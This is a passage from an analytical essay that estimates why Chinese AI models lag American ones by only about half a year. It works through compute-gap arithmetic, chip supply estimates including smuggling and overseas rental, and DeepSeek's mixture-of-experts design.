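Doubling the compute gap from 16-fold to 32-fold adds only about three months to the lag, and a gap ten times as large doesn't double the lag. This is the main reason Chinese capability hasn't fallen in proportion to compute.

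A constant compute gap also produces a constant lag, however fast both sides grow. If both multiply their compute by the same factor each year, American developers can add far more chips than Chinese ones without pulling further ahead in months. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the lag has stayed about the same because the overall compute gap has.

The lag grows slowly even if the compute gap widens. If Chinese compute grew fourfold a year while American compute grew fivefold, the expected lag would lengthen by about a month each year.

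The same arithmetic converts delays in getting chips into delays in capability. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates the effect of the November 2026 export rule in months of "compute delay", meaning how much later Chinese compute reaches a given level because of the rule. It cautions that the capability gap is probably narrower than the compute gap, because Chinese developers can distil American models, steal weights or benefit from coming second. The capability gap would be narrower even without these advantages, because algorithms keep improving while Chinese developers wait for chips. At the threefold rate, a compute delay of three months delays capability by about 1.8 months.

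### The unexplained factor

The formula can also be used to estimate the effective compute gap from the lag. If the lag is 6.5 months, the effective gap is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in that time, which is about 4 at the threefold rate. The physical gap is 16, so Chinese developers are doing about as well as they would with four times the compute and no other advantages. At the sixfold rate, the effective gap is 6.3, and the unexplained factor falls from four to about 2.5.

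The factor depends heavily on the lag used, and any lag from five to eight months is defensible. The last row of the next table takes Epoch AI's average of seven months and adds the two months that ChinaTalk allows for American companies holding models back longer than Chinese companies do.

| Lag in months | Unexplained factor, efficiency 3x a year | Unexplained factor, efficiency 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
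| 5 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

An error in the compute gap would change these numbers just as much. Epoch AI finds a sevenfold gap when it compares the two countries by where their chips are located. With that gap and a lag of 6.5 months, the unexplained factor would be 1.6 at the threefold rate and 1.1 at the sixfold rate, leaving almost nothing to explain. The sixteenfold gap is better for comparing the companies that build frontier models, but it is also an estimate.

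Several things could account for the missing factor. Chinese developers might have more chips than estimated, or get more out of each one. They might learn from American models or do better post-training, and the tests might overstate their models' capability. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese capability into domestic ones (compute, talent and data) and those derived from the US, which include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and training environments bought from the same suppliers American developers use. If the estimated compute gap already includes smuggled chips, they can't help explain the missing factor.

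These contributions multiply when measured in compute and add when measured in months. Two separate advantages, each worth a doubling of compute, would together supply the whole factor of 4, and each would shorten the lag by about three months. But an advantage shortens the lag only if American labs don't have it too. As Epoch AI notes, a technique that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow a tenfold gap. For example, a Chinese invention that halves the compute needed for training no longer shortens the lag once OpenAI also uses it.

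### The Institute for Progress calculation

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) got a similar answer. ChinaTalk reports that IFP used a 16-fold compute gap and the historical relation between compute and capability to infer an American lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. If a 16-fold gap produces a 13-month lead, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, slightly slower than the 15-fold growth used above.

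Sources disagree about what the figure of 16 measures. According to ChinaTalk, it covers all the compute the labs can use. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, describes it as the American advantage over China in compute for training AI. If the figure covers all compute, and American labs spend a larger share of theirs on serving customers than Chinese labs do, the gap in compute for building models is smaller than 16. ChinaTalk's description is the most specific available, and it fits the way IFP uses the number.

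The estimate for distillation is harder to assess. It exactly equals the expected lag of 13 months minus the measured lag of 6.5 months. If IFP had arrived at it by that subtraction, it would not be evidence about distillation, because it would include anything else that shortens the lag. ChinaTalk says that IFP calibrated the estimate against evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments training smaller models on R1's outputs, so the match may be a coincidence. But ChinaTalk also calls this evidence scarce, so the measured lag could easily have influenced IFP's choice of estimate.

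80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is the same estimate in different units. When lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, halving the lag is equivalent to taking the square root of the gap, which reduces a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one.

If IFP's estimate is correct and the lag is 6.5 months, distillation explains the entire difference. Efficient engineering, talent and everything else would have to add nothing, or be offset by disadvantages such as inferior chips and the time algorithms take to spread. That could be true, but it is a strong claim to base on a few experiments.

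The numbers fit less neatly if the true lag is nine months. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation from the expected 13 leaves 6.5, so something else must be adding 2.5 months. According to the formula above, a six-month delay in getting new algorithms would account for that.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives an estimate close to IFP's. He says in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the current gap at three to six months, so without distillation it could be nearly six to nearly 12 months. Only the top of that range is close to the lag that the compute gap alone should produce.

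### How fast do algorithms improve?

The growth of algorithmic efficiency is the least certain number in the formula. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. The central estimate is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the expected lag for a 16-fold gap is about 10 months with a five-month halving time and about 15 months with a 14-month one.

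Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. It also cites a 40% acceleration, from October 2024, in how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is growing, as measured by the research organisation METR. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

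If faster algorithmic progress caused all of the acceleration, the expected lag would be shorter than 12 months. Starting from the fifteenfold growth used above, a 40% acceleration would require efficiency to grow ninefold a year and would reduce the expected lag to about nine months. A 90% acceleration would require 34-fold efficiency growth a year and would reduce the lag to 6.5 months, in which case the observed lag would need no further explanation.

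A 34-fold improvement every year is hard to believe. The acceleration may instead have happened because reinforcement learning made each doubling of effective compute worth more points on the tests. The leader would then gain points faster but also be ahead by more points, so the expected lag in months would not change. We can't tell from the test scores alone which explanation is right.

The history of the lag slightly supports the first reading. In Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, is just below the original GPT-4, which was 14 months older. The formula would predict about that lag for a gap somewhat above 16 at the threefold rate. But four months later, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was only about four months behind. Growth rates can't shorten a lag by ten months that quickly, so noise in the scores or the timing of releases must explain much of at least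 one of these two figures.

Two Chinese reasoning models allow a rough estimate of how fast efficiency is now growing, because their developers used almost the same amount of compute. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from that November, at 4.2 × 10²⁴. R1 scores 139.3 and Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.1, a gain of about seven points a year from better methods alone. That is half the 14 points a year that OpenAI's models have gained from better methods and more compute together. If compute growing fivefold a year accounts for the other half, efficiency must be growing five- or sixfold a year, and the expected lag would be about 10 months.

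This comparison deserves little weight because it rests on one pair of models, and the uncertainty ranges of their scores are consistent with a gain of 1 to 12 points. Moonshot may also have trained Kimi K2 Thinking on the outputs of American models, in which case some of the gain is not algorithmic progress in the sense the formula requires.

The formula also assumes that an algorithm saves every developer the same share of compute. Epoch AI notes that some innovations save a larger share in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is one of them. Such innovations give a bigger advantage to developers with more compute, so the effective gap would be larger than the physical one, and the expected lag would be longer than the formula gives.

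### Post-training and double counting

It is easy to count the benefits of post-training twice. DeepSeek made R1 from V3, mostly by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used only slightly more compute than V3, yet R1 scores almost three points higher than a version of V3 released two months after R1. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on test scores would already include this gain as greater efficiency, because the score rose with little extra compute.

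The gain is then already included in g_a, where it shortens the expected lag for both sides. Also citing reinforcement learning to explain why the lag is shorter than expected would count that gain twice. Only the part of post-training that Chinese developers do better or more cheaply than American ones can contribute to the unexplained factor.

The threefold estimate, by contrast, is based on how well models predict text, so it largely leaves out the gains from post-training. Including them would raise the estimate and shorten the expected lag, which is one reason to take the sixfold rate seriously.

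Reinforcement learning also complicates the other half of the formula, the growth rates of compute and algorithmic progress. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. An estimate of training compute that covers only pretraining misses most of that increase, so it understates compute growth, and the capability gained from the missing compute looks like algorithmic progress. This may not change the expected lag much, because the formula uses only the sum of the two growth rates. Leaving out reinforcement learning matters more for the compute gap, which could be quite different there than in pretraining.

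### Models that waste compute

The formula assumes that every developer uses compute equally well, but some use it better than others. Chinchilla is the classic example. DeepMind trained it with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but used a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much data. Chinchilla scores 111.0 in Epoch AI's table, and Gopher scores 104.0. That seven-point difference equals about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

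More recently, Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower. If we used Grok 4 to represent American models, the compute gap with Kimi K2 Thinking would be about 120-fold and the expected lag would be 21 months, compared with 12 months using GPT-5. Epoch AI guesses that a Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao Pro, was also inefficient for its size.

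The next table applies the formula, at the threefold rate, to three Chinese models for which Epoch AI has compute estimates. The measured lag starts from the first American model with a higher score.

| Chinese model | American model | Compute gap | Expected lag in months | Measured lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | o1 | 10 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | GPT-5 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
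| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5 | 16 | 12.2 | 6.7 |

R1 is the outlier. OpenAI's o1 was the first full version of a new kind of model, and it scored so far above earlier models that R1 could score well below it and still be only a month behind. Counted from o1-mini, the highest-scoring American model before o1, the lag is just over four months, which is still less than half of what the formula gives. The compute estimate for o1 is also little more than a guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute in post-training.

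The two later models are more informative. They have almost the same score, although Alibaba used 3.6 times as much compute for Qwen3-Max as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking. Qwen3-Max scores about as well as its compute would predict, since its physical compute gap with GPT-5 was already close to 4. The unexplained factor appears almost entirely at Moonshot, the smaller company with fewer chips.

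## How much computing power do Chinese developers really have?

Chinese organisations had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025 and perhaps 4.6 million by October 2026. About half of the 2.8 million were chips smuggled into China or rented abroad by Chinese companies. This is far more compute than Washington intended them to have, but it doesn't explain why the lag is short, because the estimated 16-fold compute gap between American and Chinese labs already includes it.

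How Chinese labs divide their compute may explain a little. They seem to use a larger share for developing models and a smaller share for serving customers, so the gap in development compute may be closer to 11-fold.

### Legal imports and stockpiles

In spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese organisations could use, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. These are his estimates in H100-equivalents:

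| Source | Estimate | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | simulation using known cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | company reports and chip specifications |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | simulation using known data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

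The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and Nvidia designed chips specifically for China. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, each counted as one H100, in the year before the US banned them. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s. An H20 has only 15% of an H100's calculating speed, so these count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, though H20s are arguably better than H100s at running AI models for users.

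The table has no separate row for stockpiles because the other rows already include them. For example, the legal imports include about 198,000 of Nvidia's older A100s that Chinese buyers had before the first controls.

The most important stockpile, described by Lennart Heim in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), consists of chip parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy company in breach of the export controls. Heim estimates that their combined computing power is equal to that of about a million H100s. After news of the December 2024 restrictions leaked that July, Chinese companies also bought enough high-bandwidth memory to last a few years.

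Many of the "Chinese-made" chips may therefore be partly Taiwanese. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which have one die each, and 650,000 of its 910Cs, which have two. That makes 1.9 million dies. TSMC supplied more than that, so all of the chips could contain its dies. We can't tell how many do, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC also makes dies for Huawei.

### Chinese-made chips

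Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. Alibaba is second with 470,000 chips, equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. Epoch AI says Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China by rated speed, which it warns may not reflect real performance.

Huawei's output is tiny by world standards. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei this year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is nearly three times as much compute as all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count.

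Huawei's chips are also worse for training than their specifications suggest. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, compared with the 76% implied by its specifications. Developers complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented. Less than half of SMIC's dies work, compared with 90% of TSMC's, which limits supply and raises costs.

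The disadvantage grows when thousands of chips have to work together. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's newer 950DT but trains models eight to ten times as fast. The GB300's advantage is only about threefold when answering users, where memory matters more. It therefore makes sense to use Huawei chips to serve customers and save Nvidia chips for training, and Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to do this.

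### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of smuggled computing power and gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One way to estimate smuggling is to count chips where they leave legal supply chains. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged that smugglers diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents, half of them in a single case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that prosecutors and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the total. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

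The other estimate starts from the grey market in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by how much each probably sells and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower mostly because it assumes a different mix of smuggled chips. The chip counts are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk, but Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were Nvidia B200s, each with about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

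One new case can change these estimates considerably. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that Nvidia said in 2025 it had no evidence of any diversion.

Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

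### Chips rented abroad

Renting may be the largest source of computing power, and it was mostly legal until the November 2026 rule. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents starts from data centres known to serve Chinese companies, mostly in Southeast Asia. The largest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The estimate also includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

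*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an even wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies have about 16 million in total, and the upper bound appears to be roughly what remains after subtracting the compute that American labs rent. That is the most China could be renting, and the true figure is probably far lower.

The distance between China and a data centre abroad probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips there for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of the time signals take to travel. But during training, the chips exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer in China only has to send the training data and collect the finished model. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

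At least one leading developer, MiniMax, depends on rented computing power. The company states in its prospectus that it has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Heffernan (2026) recounts in *United States vs China* that Moonshot has faced accusations of training models on restricted chips in Thailand, and that China's embassy called the accusations unfounded.

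### Why the totals differ

A day after the supply count, ChinaTalk published a second article with the same title, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Its author, Nick Corvino, estimated the total from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two authors had not shared their results beforehand, so their agreement looks like strong confirmation.

Corvino's estimate that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents depends almost entirely on one guess, the share of its AI chips working at any moment. He estimates that chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need as much computing power as 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He assumes that the chips serving these uses are busy 55% of the time, so 431,000 are needed. Adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum of about 558,000. He then assumes that only 20% of all the AI chips in China's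 possession are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives the total of 2.8 million. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

Chinese companies report shortages of computing power, which would be surprising if 80% of it were idle. The demand calculation is more useful as a lower bound than as an estimate of the total.

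The other totals differ mainly in their dates and in what they include:

| Estimate | Amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk (supply) | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | around end of 2025 | chips in China and rented abroad |
| Epoch AI (smuggling report) | about 2 million H100-equivalents | end of 2025 | chips in China, including smuggled ones |
| IFP | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | October 2026 | chips in China and rented abroad |
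| Epoch AI (customs records) | about 10% of world compute | 2022 to October 2026 | chips by location |
| CSIS | 4.6 million chips | end of 2025 | AI chips, regardless of speed |

Epoch AI says that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's total without rented chips is 1.8 million, so the two estimates roughly agree on the compute inside China. They are not independent, however, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

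Epoch AI's count by owner doesn't include the chips Chinese companies rent in their totals. It also left out smuggled chips until 30 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so older versions give China a smaller share.

IFP's total is higher mostly because its estimate is later. ServerNews reports that about 1 million of IFP's 4.6 million are in foreign clouds, which leaves 3.6 million in China, twice ChinaTalk's figure for about ten months earlier. Growth this fast is plausible because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

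China's official statistics give a slightly lower figure. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that the industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI compute at the end of June 2026, and another agency counted 2,450 a month later. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The July figure equals about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only half that if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, in which case IFP's estimate may be too high.

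*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, also arrives at 4.6 million, but the match with IFP's figure is a coincidence. CSIS counts accelerators, so a weak H20 counts as much as a B200. By this count the United States has only about three times as many chips as China, which greatly understates its advantage in computing power.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, or 2.3 times as much. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute, so China is short of chips rather than buildings to put them in.

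### One training run needs few chips

Heim argues in the RAND commentary that export controls affect an economy long before they affect a single training run. He compares AI chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products, sell them everywhere or test many new ones. Similarly, a country short of chips can set aside enough for one competitive model, but it will have fewer leading companies.

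The figures in the next table support him. They show how many H100-equivalents some training runs would need to finish in 90 days, if each H100-equivalent did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Cunningham estimated the compute for the two 2026 models, LongCat 2.0 (from the delivery company Meituan) and Kimi K3 (from Moonshot). Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat.

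| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Share of China's 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 0.04% |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7,700 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 161,000 | 6% |

Even a run the size of Grok 4's, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, would take only 6% of China's compute. The experiments and other work before a final run need much more, and Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of the total. If it is a fifth, developing Kimi K3 in 90 days would take about 39,000 H100-equivalents, still under 2% of the supply. Developing a model with a final run the size of Grok 4's would take about 800,000, or 29%, and no single Chinese company is likely to have that many.

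Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows both sides of Heim's argument. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion. That is 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. But if Huawei linked all of Horinger's chips and got 30% of their rated speed, it could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 12 days. The run would take two to four weeks if we allow for breakdowns and restarts using Cunningham's assumptions.

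Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. LongCat is competent but well short of the frontier, so the run shows that Chinese chips can handle this much training, but not that they can produce a leading model.

Heim's argument explains how Chinese developers can compete at all, but not why they are only about half a year behind. American developers also use only a small part of their compute for final runs and can concentrate their chips just as well. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but they didn't.

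China also doesn't concentrate its compute as much as it could. Dozens of companies develop language models, and Chinese state media call the competition the "Hundred Model War", according to Blablová and Rahman. This dispersion is also why the gap between labs can be 16-fold when the gap between countries is only sevenfold. CSIS argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough compute in one lab to match American models.

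### Where the shortage shows

The chip shortage is easiest to see when a new model attracts many users. A few days after launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot admitted that the model was extremely slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model that summer to avoid similar trouble, and usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common, according to Mint. The US had stopped H20 exports that April, and Mint concluded that the main bottleneck was chips for running models rather than training them.

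More imports and more Chinese chips did not end the shortage of computing power. In February 2026, Zhipu raised the prices of its coding plans by more than 30% because of surging demand, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity after releasing Kimi K3 in July, and stopped taking new subscribers while it added servers. Publishing a model's weights reduces some of the demand on its developer's servers, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

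A popular launch can overload any company, so these cases alone don't prove a national shortage. DeepSeek may have enough chips for its users. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, its founder reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to DeepSeek's smaller model. He estimates demand, excluding the free chatbot, at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day.

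Fewer experiments are harder to see from outside, but they show up in the accounts. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives these figures for spending on compute:

| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $4.1 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Running models | $2.7 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Share for research and development | 60% | 78% | 95% |

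An experiment that costs $10 million would use up 7% of MiniMax's yearly research compute but only 0.2% of Anthropic's.

The gap is much wider for running models than for developing them. Anthropic spent 54 times as much as the two Chinese companies combined on running models, but only 13 times as much on research and development. Chinese labs have fewer paying users, and the shortage of chips keeps some potential users away, so a larger share of their compute goes into building models.

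### How much this explains

If other Chinese labs divide their compute as MiniMax and Zhipu do, and other American labs divide theirs as Anthropic does, a 16-fold gap in total compute becomes an 11-fold gap in compute for research and development. At the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, the lag formula then gives an expected lag of just under 11 months instead of just over 12. The unexplained factor falls from about 2.5–4 to about 1.8–2.8.

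This is a rough estimate. Alibaba and ByteDance have far more users than MiniMax or Zhipu and may divide their compute differently. Epoch AI took Anthropic's figures from press reports, which included the company's own projections. If ServerNews is right that IFP's 16-fold gap refers only to training compute, the adjustment doesn't apply.

Smuggled and rented chips help Chinese developers. Without them, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to under 1.4 million. If Chinese labs lost compute in the same proportion, the gap between labs would be about 33-fold instead of 16-fold, and the expected lag would be about three months longer. But the 16-fold gap already counts what Chinese labs rent, and IFP includes smuggled chips in its estimate of China's compute. The 12-month expected lag therefore already includes this three-month reduction.

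Only chips that IFP missed could make a further difference, and there are probably too few of them to account for the whole missing factor. China would need 2.5 to 4 times its estimated compute, or roughly 11 to 18 million H100-equivalents, when the whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If smuggling and rental were both at the top of their ranges instead of at the median, China would have about 1.7 million more, bringing its total to less than 1.4 times IFP's estimate.

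However, Huawei's chips perform poorly in training. If Chinese-made chips are a third of the supply and only half as useful for training as their ratings suggest, China's effective training compute is about a sixth smaller than the totals imply. The loss is smaller for labs that train on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's to serve customers. Overall, the way Chinese labs get and use their chips probably accounts for a factor of between 1 and 1.5, or less than two months of lag.

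## How do they train and run models on less compute?

Chinese developers build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. They also do most of the arithmetic with less precise numbers and compress the data a model keeps in memory during a long conversation. DeepSeek-V3 needed about a tenth as many operations per training token as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did worse on DeepSeek's tests.

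But American developers use most of the same methods or have their own equivalents, so these savings do little to shorten the lag. The savings that only Chinese developers have are probably equivalent to having 1 to 1.5 times as much compute, which shortens the lag by less than two months.

### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek described V3 in unusual detail in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per token for each active parameter, its pretraining took

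6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This rule ignores the computation needed to compare tokens with one another. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by the DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), includes it and gives 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek gives the chip time in H800-hours (one H800 chip running for an hour):

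| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for pretraining are believable. Pretraining would take 54 days on its 2,048 chips, with each chip doing 3.4 to 3.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, depending on how operations are counted. That is 35–39% of the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is good but not extraordinary.

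The $5.6 million is these hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out wages and data. V3's post-training used examples from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours presumably don't include training that model. If the final run used a fifth or less of the project's compute, as Cunningham suggests for newer models, the chip time for the whole project was worth at least $28 million.

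In September 2026, American security agencies claimed that DeepSeek had been able to understate its costs because it had trained on American models' outputs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

The figure for V3's training cost is misleading mainly when people compare it with an American company's total spending. GPT-5's training would have cost about $110 million at V3's price and speed per chip, based on Epoch AI's speculative compute estimate. That is 20 times V3's cost, but far less than the billions that OpenAI spends.

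### Mixture of experts

V3 has 61 layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part, which contains most of the parameters, then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the feed-forward parameters. A mixture of experts instead divides the feed-forward part into many small blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few.

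V3 has experts in 58 of its layers. Each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that every token uses. A token goes through the layer in four steps:

1. A small component called the router compares the token's vector (a list of 7,168 numbers) with a learned vector for each of the 256 experts. This gives 256 scores.
2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores and rescales those scores to add up to one.
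3. The eight experts and the shared expert each process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting the eight by their scores, and adds the result to the token's vector.

Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters in total. The 257 experts in each of 58 layers therefore hold 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or 23 billion parameters. Attention and other parts bring the total used per token to about 37 billion.

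V3 therefore needs one-eighteenth of the compute of a dense model with 671 billion parameters, but that model would probably be better, so it is fairer to compare V3 with dense models of similar ability. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token for V3, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 beat both models in DeepSeek's tests, so the saving is between 1.6-fold and tenfold, though some of it may come from better data or training.

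If the router sends too many tokens to the same few experts, the chips holding the other experts have to wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a bias to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

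Researchers at Google developed the mixture of experts for language models between 2017 and 2021, and DeepSeek refined it with smaller experts, shared experts and a new balancing method. Other developers have since trained models with DeepSeek's version. The two largest models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) follow its expert design, and the Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has the same number of layers and experts as DeepSeek-V3. This adoption is good evidence that the design works, but it doesn't show how much compute the design saves.

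Newer models tend to use an even smaller share of their parameters. The compute figures here use the same six-operations rule, and the figure for Kimi K3 again uses Cunningham's assumption of 35 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
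| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two V4 models. One of them, V4-Flash, took about a quarter less compute to train than the original V3. It trained on more than twice as many tokens, but with about a third of the active parameters. Before post-training, it beat V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks.

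### Keeping the chips busy

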